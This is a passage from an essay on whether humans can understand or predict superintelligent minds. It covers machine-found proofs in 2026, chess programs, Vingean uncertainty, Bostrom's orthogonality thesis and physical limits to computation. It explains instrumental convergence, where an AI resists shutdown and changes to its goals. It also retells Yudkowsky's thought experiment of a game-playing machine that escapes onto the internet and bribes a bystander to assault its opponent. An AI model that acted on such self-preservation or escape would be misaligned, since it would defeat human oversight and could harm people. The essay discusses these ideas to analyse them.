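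The comparison with computers is incomplete because running a program is not the same as understanding what it does. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out by hand every calculation that a chess program makes, and find an excellent move without knowing why it was good. Deutsch can answer that understanding is itself something a brain computes, so some program would produce it. But that program might be too large for a human brain to hold, and universality does not rule this out.

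An explanation could be too long for any human being to understand. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so someone who took in one step every second, without sleeping, would die before finishing an explanation with three billion steps. A thousand people could check it by dividing the work, but none of them would understand the whole.

Some short mathematical statements can be proved, but only by proofs too long for anyone to read. This follows from a result of 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical method can decide, for every statement in the standard language of logic, whether it has a proof. Suppose a formula could give, from the length of a statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it had one. You could then decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every string of symbols up to that limit. Since no method can do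 this, no formula can limit how long the proofs of short statements get. Adding new axioms can shorten particular proofs, and most of the statements involved may be of no interest, but nothing guarantees that a truth that is simple to state has a short explanation.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the equations of black holes, shares Deutsch's optimism but does not base it on the theory of computation. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he writes that once the mind notices that it is confined, it looks for a way out and often finds one. History contains many examples, but the remark covers only limits that people notice. People in the imaginary world of whole numbers never came across a fraction, so they had no way of noticing that limit.

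Deutsch and the defenders of closure disagree less than they seem to. Even if Deutsch is right that there is no higher type of mind, people as they are now could still be unable to understand a great deal because their lives are too short and their memories too small. He expects people to extend both. Moravec gives the same answer, but it concerns altered human beings.

### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

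Until recently there was no evidence to test these arguments against, because no other mind knew anything that people didn't. Chess now offers a small test. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from the program that human players did not have and teach them to four grandmasters.

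AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for patterns in those numbers that went with the program's choice of one plan over another. The researchers treated each pattern as a candidate concept and tried to teach it to a second network that did not already play that way. They discarded the concept if training on examples of it did not help the second network choose better moves in new positions. The preprint reports that this check removed 97.6% of the candidates.

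Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated several concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero preferred in them, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, but they failed to learn one of the concepts.

The sample was only four players, and each phase had so few puzzles that the smallest gain amounts to about one extra solution. Some of the improvement could also come from practice. The larger gains are still hard to dismiss, and they suggest that people can learn ideas from examples even when no human player had thought of those ideas before.

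We cannot tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because Schut and colleagues chose concepts that were easy to teach, keeping about 24 of every thousand candidates. Some of the other 976 were probably not concepts in any useful sense, and others may make sense only together with much else that the program knows. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a consistent result in a different program of grandmaster strength. Its early internal layers matched human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, matched with only 50 to 65%. A poor match shows that a program does not think in our terms, but people may still be able to learn its terms, as the grandmasters partly did with AlphaZero's.

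### The machine proofs of 2026

Mathematics gives a better test, because a proof is a kind of explanation, and in 2026 machines began to produce proofs that the best human mathematicians had failed to find. On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model. The next day the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog, in a post that appears with *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

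The most important result for computer science was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns. The conjecture is that even when a solution exists that satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is computationally intractable, in the sense that computer scientists call NP-hard. It implies many other results about problems that computers cannot solve even approximately.

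Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the first evening she told him that the paper read as if its writer were on psychedelics. It cited earlier work without explaining how it could apply, and it relied on a "completely new bizarre code" that looked like "alien craziness". She needed another AI model to collect the basic claims from across the text.

By October 30, 24 days after the release, Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. She announced a two-hour talk to give other specialists her "mental map" of the proof, with the first hour for background. She now had a short name for the new idea, "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard way of writing information with so much repetition that a few spot checks can reveal cheating.

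Much of what surrounds the new construction was already familiar. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the ideas in OpenAI's release, describes a test that adds noise, meaning small random changes, to an input and checks that the answer stays the same. The noise rarely changes an honest answer. Dishonest answers that pass must have a simple structure, and a theorem that people had already proved deals with them. Three researchers tried to reach that point in 2018 by making the test more complicated, but could not fit the result into the rest of the argument, whereas the machine kept the test simple and used a different kind of noise.

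Specialists also worked through the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which says roughly that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about typical, unstructured inputs. Turturean (2026) reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that the mathematical statements came from AI models running in a research system he had built at the company Physical Superintelligence. He gave the proof to four researchers at MIT and Stanford. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) set it out in four main steps in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* and explained how each relates to earlier work.

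The conjecture is about polynomials that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the result when that bit flips. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies noticeably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence. If this is true, an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one, because the probability that a quantum algorithm outputs yes is a polynomial of this type. The ordinary computer reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the remaining bits hardly matter.

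Blanc and colleagues' proof is easier to follow than the original but gives a weaker bound. Ignoring constant factors, the original guarantees an influence of at least V^(5/2)/d^6, where V is the variance and d the degree, while theirs guarantees only V^8/d^12. For a variance of 0.1 and a degree of 10, that is 10^−20 instead of about 3 × 10^−9. A central step shows that if you can always certify a function's value with a few bits, or with a little weight spread over many, then some bit has a large influence. Blanc and colleagues knew of no earlier proof of this, even for the simplest case. Two mathematicians had proposed a similar approach in 2023, but it relied on a conjecture to which Blanc and colleagues describe a counterexample.

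Even Aaronson, one of the two people who made the conjecture, does not fully understand the proof, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. He considers it correct because a computer has checked a formal version and leading researchers have explained it. Mathematicians often rely on one another in this way, and did so before machines wrote any proofs.

An idea can be very hard to find without being especially hard to follow. Specialists had looked for a proof of each conjecture for years, but nobody had thought of the arguments behind either proof before machines found them. People with the right training could then follow the arguments they had time to study. In a smaller case, an amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* quotes the mathematician Jared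 Lichtman, who called the raw proof "quite poor". Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened it to its main idea, a well-known formula that nobody had thought to use on that problem.

This is evidence against the view that machine mathematics would be incomprehensible from the start, but it is weak evidence about whether some things are unthinkable for humans. People had posed all of these problems in their own terms, and each step of a formal proof is simple enough to check. If some truths are beyond any human mind, proofs of human conjectures are an unlikely place to find them. The experts also had machines to help them, as in the restated thesis, and so far that help has worked.

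### Proof and understanding

Klainerman defends human mathematics by distinguishing checking a proof from understanding it. He compares two nineteenth-century results about equations that contain the fifth or a higher power of the unknown. Niels Abel proved that no general formula can solve them using only arithmetic and roots. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating the question to the symmetries among an equation's solutions. Galois's idea transformed algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof. Klainerman says that a machine could establish a fact by working through a vast number of cases and give little insight into why it holds.

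He makes a similar point about computer checking. Programs such as Lean can confirm that every step of a proof follows from the one before, but they cannot confirm that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant by the original question, or explain why the result matters. Someone who has only the certificate is like the child who knew that the Poincaré conjecture was true but could not say what it meant.

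The gap between proof and understanding predates AI. Klainerman's own field has a complete proof that black holes are stable, but it runs to well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that reveals the essential mechanism. He is less convincing when he claims that only people can invent concepts. Moshkovitz singles out the new code as the innovation in the Unique Games proof, so a machine seems to have supplied at least one idea that specialists found worth naming. Klainerman could reply that one clever construction is not a theory on the scale of Galois's, and so far that is true.

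The speed at which machines produce proofs may turn out to limit human understanding more than the difficulty of the proofs. Aaronson reports that the model behind the October release spent about three hours on each problem and solved roughly a tenth of the 4,000 it tried. Moshkovitz and some of the best people in her field needed more than three weeks to work through one proof. At a month each, a single group would take 31 years to absorb all 372. Many groups can share the work, and machines can help explain the proofs, as Astra did for Moshkovitz. For some results, Anthropic has also tried having human experts write up a digested version before the announcement. But if proofs keep arriving faster than people can study them, most could go unread, even if a patient person could have understood every one.

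## Can the behaviour of a more intelligent mind be predicted?

Specialists could study the machine proofs of 2026 after they were written, but a forecaster has the harder task of saying what a more intelligent mind will do before it acts. Vinge met this problem as a young writer, when he sent the editor John Campbell a story about amplified intelligence. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recalls the exchange in a passage that opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment.

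### The argument from the chessboard

The case that Campbell was right usually starts from chess:

1. Suppose you could say, in every position, exactly where a stronger player would move.
2. You could then make that move yourself whenever you faced the same position.
3. You would therefore play as well as the stronger player, who would not be stronger after all.
4. So you cannot foresee all the moves of a stronger player.
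5. In practically every activity, a superintelligence would be the stronger player and human beings the weaker ones.
6. So if superintelligences decide most of what happens, human beings cannot foresee what will happen.

Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which sorted singularity theories into three schools, summarised the argument that a more intelligent mind cannot be predicted. It used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. On this view, someone who could predict Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess at its level. Yudkowsky was describing a view he does not share.

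The first four steps are hard to dispute if you have to make the prediction in your own head. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue could find its next move by giving the copy the same position, but the copy would be computing the move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to prediction without a machine's help. Programmers who try to build a superhuman player give up their own ability to predict its moves. The steps also concern predicting all of a player's moves, since even a beginner can often predict a single one, such as a grandmaster recapturing a queen.

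The weak point is step 6, which passes from the moves to what happens as a result of them.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. He could only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move himself, so his guesses for both would be identical. He still believes that Kasparov is better, and so can make the testable prediction that the game will end in a winning position for Kasparov. A vast number of positions fit that prediction, but it could easily fail because a vast number of others do not.

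In his everyday example, he is in an unfamiliar city and a friend is driving him to the airport. He cannot predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport, even if he does not know where the journey starts. Astronomers predict the movements of the planets by calculating forward step by step from their present positions. The passenger instead reasons from the destination, relying on the facts that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

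A chess spectator can often predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score is about 0.76 at a gap of 200 points, 0.91 at 400 and 0.99 at 800, so a bet on the stronger player becomes safer as the gap widens. Suppose a spectator can guess each of the stronger player's moves one time in three. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is then about one in 12 billion billion, yet at an 800-point gap the same spectator could bet on that player and hardly ever lose.

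Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this combination, in which we become less sure of a player's next move and surer of how the game will end as the player gets stronger. Arbital shows that our beliefs about the result are not just our beliefs about the moves added together. Its example is an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which one Deep Blue would choose, you give each of them 5%, and RandomBlue picks one at random. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to do far better against RandomBlue.

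If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something good that you missed, and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder drawn at random. Besides Deep Blue's likely moves, you know that it chooses moves because they lead to winning. You need this extra knowledge only because you cannot work through all the continuations yourself.

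One reader commented under Yudkowsky's essay that there is nothing strange about this. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many guests arrive. The comment is right, and it supports Yudkowsky's case, since it shows that prediction from goals is an ordinary practice that works for anything that reliably corrects for disturbances. But it works for the thermostat partly because we know what a thermostat can and can't do, including that it can't hold a room at 20°C during a house fire.

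### Unknown rules and the air conditioner

The rules of chess specify everything that can happen on the board, which is true of few other activities. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice still knows that it will not knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, greater intelligence gives no advantage against a person who knows the basic strategy, because that person can always force a draw.

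Even in tic-tac-toe, a player is safe from a more intelligent opponent only if that opponent can do nothing but make moves on the board. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that uses its transistors as a radio transmitter, escapes onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the other player in the face. The machine's options would have included actions in the outside world from the start, although the other player thought it was limited to the nine squares.

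LessWrong illustrates *strong uncontainability* with the air conditioner. Someone in the tenth century, asked how people in the twentieth might cool a house, would understand the problem and might offer clever answers, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but could not have suggested an air conditioner. Even if they had imagined its exact blueprint, they would have had no reason to think it would cool anything, because it depends on a relation between the pressure and temperature of a gas that they did not know, and on electricity to drive the compressor. Lessons in the missing physics would have made the blueprint intelligible, so the air conditioner was unconceived in the tenth century but not unthinkable.

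Suppose someone had told this observer that people a thousand years later would want cool houses and would be extremely good at getting what they wanted. The observer could have correctly predicted cool houses, but the same reasoning would have predicted that people would cheaply turn lead into gold, which many have also wanted. Knowing an agent's goal and believing it is very capable does not tell you whether the goal is attainable. You also need to know the rules that determine what is possible, and people in the tenth century had many of them wrong.

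Predicting from an agent's goals also covers only the results the agent is aiming at, not the side effects. The observer would not have foreseen that the chlorofluorocarbons used as refrigerants would damage the ozone layer, because nobody was trying to damage it. Similarly, Yudkowsky's passenger can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether the car will scratch another car on the way.

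We may be better placed than people of the tenth century to predict what a more intelligent mind could do, but it is not clear by how much. A pessimistic argument on LessWrong is inductive. People of the tenth century could not foresee the strategies of the twentieth, even though both had the same kind of brain, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of nature. However, some subjects are so thoroughly explored that even an arbitrarily clever agent should be unable to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. The apparent absence of alien visitors is also weak evidence that physics does not allow travel faster than light, since their absence would be even harder to explain if it did.

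The reassuring arguments apply best to physics and chemistry. They hardly apply to human psychology, which LessWrong describes as complicated, full of unknown pathways, and a source of past surprises. It is therefore much safer to predict that a superintelligence will not travel faster than light than to predict that it will not persuade someone to do something.

### Bostrom's three grounds

In chess we also know the opponent's goal, but we may not know a superintelligence's. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the thesis is true, we can't infer what a mind wants from how intelligent it is. Bostrom still offers three grounds for prediction, which he repeated in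 his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The most direct ground is the designers' competence, an argument he had already put to Vinge in 1998. If the designers succeed in giving the machine the goal they intended, we know what it will pursue. He adds that a more intelligent machine will pursue it more resourcefully. But if the designers get the goal slightly wrong, a more capable machine will reach the wrong result more reliably.

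Bostrom's second ground for prediction is inheritance, since a machine made by copying a particular human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, perhaps even after it was enhanced to superintelligence. He advises caution, because the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt those motives.

The remaining ground for prediction requires almost no knowledge of an agent's final goal. Some intermediate aims are useful for nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals should share them. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist, so a machine that counts grains of sand and one that works on curing malaria both have a reason to avoid destruction. Both also have a reason to resist changes to their goals, since a machine that no longer had the goal of curing malaria would stop working on it. Bostrom calls this instrumental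 convergence and thinks it predicts behaviour better as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it achieve its goal.

Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carried electrical power efficiently from one place to another without knowing what the power was for. So we might be more certain of the builders' methods than of their purposes.

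Bostrom adds qualifications. An agent might deliberately change its own goals, for example by coming to value honesty for its own sake so that others could trust its promises. It might also drop part of a complicated goal that took up too much storage. The argument for self-preservation applies only to agents whose goals extend into the future, since a machine that cared only about finishing today's calculation would have little reason to mind what happened to it tomorrow. A claim about most possible goals also may not hold for the particular goals that engineers choose to build in.

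Even where instrumental convergence holds, it supports only coarse predictions. We may be able to predict that a superintelligence will want energy, but not whether it will build reactors, buy electricity, or do something as foreign to us as the air conditioner would have been to people in the tenth century.

### Hanson's emulated workers

Robin Hanson, who in 1998 objected to Vinge's claim that we cannot foresee life after the singularity, later wrote a book describing such a world. *The Age of Em* (2016) supposes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. Hanson uses economics, sociology and engineering to work out in great detail how these emulated people, or "ems", would live, including their cities, working hours and friendships.

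Hanson's prediction about wages is an example of the method. An employer who needs another worker can copy one who is already good at the job and pay only for the hardware that runs the copy. As long as ems earn more than the hardware costs, employers gain by making more copies, and the extra workers push wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. Since employers copy the best workers, most ems descend from a small number of very productive humans. Typical ems think about a thousand times faster than we do, and their economy doubles about every month. Hanson expects the period to last only a year or two of calendar time, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

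Ems are weakly superhuman by Vinge's definitions, so Hanson's book shows that someone can write at length and intelligibly about a world run by greater minds. But Hanson relies on Bostrom's idea of inheritance to do this. Because ems are people, he can apply what social scientists know about people to them. He has much less to say about what would follow the em era, when minds might no longer resemble ours.

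A detailed forecast is also easier to get wrong. If a scenario makes ten independent claims and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 11%. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and AI built in other ways has advanced much further, so Hanson's assumption that emulations would come first now looks unlikely. That weakens his forecast, but not his point that we can reason about the future beyond the singularity.

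### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a formal impossibility result in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

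This rules out someone who predicts every decision correctly, but not someone who gets 99 in 100 right. Yampolskiy accepts this, granting that statistical predictions can do better than chance and that people can often foresee the overall result without foreseeing the intermediate steps.

The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have reached it unaided. But a traveller with a timetable can predict when trains will leave without being able to run a railway. If a superintelligence published its plans and kept to them, people could predict it too. If it were only faster than people, a person might reproduce its decisions given enough time, though too late to be useful. The proof holds for predictions that people work out for themselves, in time to use them, about a mind whose decisions are better than theirs.

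Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", the size of the change in an observer's beliefs after seeing what happens. If you gave each of 20 moves a 5% chance, seeing the actual move gives you log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits of surprise. If you were 99% sure that the stronger player would win, the win gives you only about 0.014 bits. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. That may be roughly right for the moves, but the opposite is true of the result, because according to the Elo figures a larger gap makes the stronger player's win less surprising.

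Yampolskiy also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of them, the only way to learn the exact pattern after a million steps is to run all million. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler automata could still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of such systems without the small-scale details.

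Yampolskiy concludes from this that AI can be made safer but never perfectly safe. The proof alone does not establish that, because a person might be certain of a harmless result without knowing how the machine would reach it. Yampolskiy also assumes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state, and that the great majority of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Someone who knows the result but not the path therefore can't rule out harm. This worry is serious, and the ozone layer is a good example of it, but it rests on a claim about the world rather than a theorem.

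### A limit that needs no superior mind

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, whether or not a more intelligent mind is involved. His targets were Marxism and other theories that claim to find laws of historical development. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out the argument and criticises it. Popper reasons that the growth of knowledge influences history, and that we cannot predict this growth because to predict a discovery we would already have to know what it is.

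Mises Wire objects that this is true only by definition. A professor might tell a class that they will fail to answer some of the exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is correct, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper has not shown by logic that people will discover things that nobody now knows.

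The objection is sound, but the argument is easy to repair. Past centuries produced an enormous amount of knowledge that nobody had anticipated, and Mises Wire agrees that this will very probably continue. Popper's conclusion then holds for details, as a well-supported claim about the world instead of a logical truth. General forecasts are still possible, because people can sometimes foresee what an invention will do before anyone can make it. At the beginning of the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one.

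Alasdair MacIntyre's example in *After Virtue* (1981) rules out even that possibility for inventions that need a new concept. As The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* summarises it, nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because the forecaster would have had to explain what a wheel was, and so would already have invented it. People could predict television because they already had the ideas of seeing and of sending things over a distance.

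MacIntyre lists this as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. Another is that people cannot predict some of their own future actions. Someone who has not yet decided whether to accept a job can't predict the decision, because working it out would mean making it. The chess argument has the same form, but here the person predicting is also the person being predicted, so the unpredictability doesn't depend on a difference in intelligence.

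### What greater minds would add

If people already cannot foresee inventions that nobody has conceived, greater minds might only increase the number of such inventions. Suppose forecasts become worthless after a hundred major discoveries. At two discoveries a year, people can forecast about fifty years ahead. If machines made discoveries a hundred times faster, people could forecast only six months ahead. This is a large difference, but one of degree, and it fits Hanson's picture of a fog better than Vinge's picture of a wall.

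Vinge's Principle also suggests a difference of degree, because the same limit applies to any mind that deals with a smarter one. A superintelligence that designed a more capable successor would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor would do. Yudkowsky notes that even an AI less capable than we are can surprise us by searching among possibilities where people have difficulty looking.

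A change in motives would be more substantial. The tenth-century observer could guess that people in the twentieth would want cool houses in summer because the observer wanted one too. Historians and novelists rely on this shared human nature, as does Hanson in writing about ems. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the builders of an artificial mind might unintentionally give it goals that no human has ever had, and we could no longer assume the shared motives that most prediction from goals depends on. But the mind would be hard to predict because its goals were strange, not because it was highly intelligent. A machine of modest ability with a bizarre goal would be just as hard to predict, though probably easier to stop.

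Vinge's claim requires a superintelligence to differ from us in kind, which would mean it had strategies that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them work. LessWrong leaves open whether a superintelligence would have such powers, and compares the possibility to a chimpanzee coming across an air conditioner. The chess argument does not help settle this, because commentators can often work out afterwards why a stronger player's baffling move was good, as Moshkovitz and colleagues did with a machine's proof.

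In the passage about Campbell's letter, Vinge describes the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and adds that the world will "pass beyond our understanding". The arguments about prediction support the first description, at least for the details of what greater minds would do. But people replace failed models with better ones fairly often, so needing new models does not mean the world has passed beyond understanding.

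## Is there a most that any mind could think or do?

The limit thesis concerns human beings as they are now and leaves open how far greater minds could go. Some writers have claimed that those minds would also meet a limit, with thought approaching a final state in which little or nothing is left to discover or achieve. This claim is almost the reverse of Vinge's wall, because anyone who knows where a process must end already knows something about what lies beyond the wall.

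### The Omega Point

The best-known version comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. Teilhard thought the universe had grown more complex over its history, from atoms to cells to brains, and believed that consciousness rises with complexity. He expected people and their machines to join into a single thinking layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. The noosphere would reach a critical point and then converge on the Omega Point, where all minds unite with one another and with God but remain distinct persons.

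Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, argues that Teilhard was almost certainly the first to describe accelerating technology leading to superhuman intelligence, and that many transhumanists work within this scheme without knowing where it came from. Steinhart makes the scheme more exact by replacing consciousness with computing power, where one computer is more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but the other cannot simulate it. This is clearer than Teilhard's own language, but it may no longer describe what he meant. P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism* quotes the theologian Ilia Delio, who thinks that Teilhard wanted to deepen the process of biological life, not to escape its limits through technology.

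Teilhard thought that spreading through space would be a dead end. Steinhart explains in modern terms that matter can do only a finite amount of computing, so an expanding intelligence eventually reaches a limit. Teilhard believed that intelligence would get past this limit by ceasing to depend on matter. Steinhart suggests that it might run on a deeper level of physics, made up of infinitely powerful computers, but nobody has evidence that such a level exists. Teilhard was also sure, as a matter of faith, that no war, plague or other accident would stop humanity before its intelligence became independent of matter.

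The physicist Frank Tipler tried to derive the Omega Point from known physics. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, needs a universe that stops expanding and collapses, an ending that cosmologists call a big crunch. Life could then think without limit, for these reasons:

1. In a closed universe (one of finite size without an edge), the positive energy of matter and radiation exactly balances the negative energy of gravity.
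2. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the energy available to life rises without limit.
3. Life steers the collapse so that light can travel all the way round the universe again and again, and no region loses contact with the others.
4. Infinitely many of these journeys fit into the finite time that remains. If each one counts as the tick of a clock, life has an infinite time in which to think.
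5. The knowledge that life possesses therefore grows to infinity.

At every moment before the end, minds would know a finite amount and have more to learn, so this is not a ceiling in the ordinary sense. Knowledge would be complete only at the end point, and no life comes after it.

Tipler goes further and argues that the laws of physics require all this to happen. He reasons that if the universe expanded forever, black holes would evaporate and destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids, so the universe must collapse. He reports the astronomer Martin Rees's objection that many physicists do not accept that evaporating black holes would destroy information. Without that premise, Tipler has not shown that these events must happen, though they may still be possible.

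Even the possibility came into doubt in 1998, when astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) concludes that this refutes the core assumption of Tipler's theory. Tipler replies that our descendants will convert ordinary matter entirely into energy, and that this will stop the acceleration. They could never travel far enough to do this everywhere, so he also assumes that other intelligent species, which nobody has observed, live roughly 10 billion light years apart and will all do the same.

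The fate of the universe has since become less certain. Cosmologists call whatever drives the acceleration dark energy, and the simplest theory treats it as constant. *Impact of a negative cosmological constant on the reconstruction of dark energy* (2026) reports that recent galaxy surveys, combined with other data, favour a dark energy that changes over time, at a strength of 2.8 to 4.2 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a signal that strong about once in 200 tries at the low end and once in 37,000 at the high end. Physicists usually ask for 5 sigma, a chance of less than one in a million, before they claim a discovery. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits one model to such data and finds that the universe would end in a big crunch, while *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) lists a crunch as one of three possible endings. A crunch would meet only the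 first of Tipler's conditions, since life would still have to survive until then and steer the collapse.

### From the sixth epoch to a solved world

Kurzweil predicts a similar end state without a collapse. He divides history into six epochs. Over the first four, the universe comes to hold information in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns matter into computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows. *Immortality through AI?* (Faruque, 2026) summarises the latest version, which puts us near the end of the fourth epoch.

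The past epochs are weak evidence for the future ones. Kurzweil chose four developments out of billions of years because they lead towards computers, and someone interested in plants would have chosen others. Steinhart, who is sympathetic, says we can argue at most that humanity or another civilisation has some probability of reaching the later stages. Kurzweil doubts that there is a final stage. He thinks evolution moves towards our idea of God without ever reaching it, and that whether the universe collapses or expands for ever is "a decision yet to be made" by intelligence.

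Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when it has attained nearly every capability that physics allows. The idea does not depend on any cosmic purpose. He does not claim that every civilisation gets there, since some might destroy themselves first or stop trying. He claims only that if discovery and invention go on long enough, few useful things will be left to invent.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" that has reached technological maturity and governs itself well. Machines do everything that needs doing, and do it better than people. People would lose paid work, but the larger change would be that they no longer needed to do many unpaid things themselves. A person who runs to stay healthy could take a drug instead, and a parent could leave a child with a machine that was better at raising it. Bostrom asks what would then give anyone a purpose. His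 answers include goals that people set themselves and can reach only by their own efforts, as in a game, and traditions that nobody else can continue for them.

Readers can follow Bostrom's description, as they can Hanson's of ems, because the inhabitants' wishes resemble ours. Bostrom would have much less to go on if the inhabitants were merging minds like Vinge's. Technological maturity is also an upper limit on what a civilisation can do, but not necessarily on what it can know. People who had every possible tool could keep finding new theorems.

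### How much can a kilogram compute?

Physicists can put numbers on part of this ceiling. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the most that one kilogram of matter could do if it were a perfect computer. His reasoning can be put without much mathematics:

1. A computer works by changing physical states, for example by flipping a bit from 0 to 1.
2. Quantum mechanics sets a shortest time in which a system can pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. The more energy the system has, the shorter this time is. It equals πħ/2E, where E is the energy and ħ is a constant of nature.
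3. A system with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second.
4. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules.
5. The most it could do is therefore about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

The maximum total number of operations per second is the same however engineers arrange the machine. If they divide the energy among a thousand processors, each one runs a thousand times more slowly. Memory has a separate limit, set by the number of distinguishable states the matter can be in. For a kilogram of matter in one litre, the limit is roughly 10^31 bits.

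In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. By the higher figure, Lloyd's kilogram could do the work of about 5 × 10^34 brains. If computers started at 10^15 operations a second and doubled in speed every 18 months, they would reach the kilogram's limit after about 119 doublings, or less than 180 years.

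Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach these limits, however ingenious computer designers are. Almost all the energy of an ordinary laptop is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* calculates that gravity makes the bound stricter, by a factor of about a thousand for a machine that does many things at once and a billion for one that works step by step.

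A civilisation could compute with more than a kilogram of matter, but Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, found a limit on how much it could ever compute. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so a civilisation can gather only a finite amount of energy. The acceleration also keeps space slightly above absolute zero, and processing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature. Dividing the available energy by that minimum gives about 1.35 × 10^120 bits. They conclude that computing power cannot keep doubling at its historical rate for more than 600 years. Doubling every 18 months for that long would multiply it by about 2.6 × 10^120.

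### Speed and intelligence

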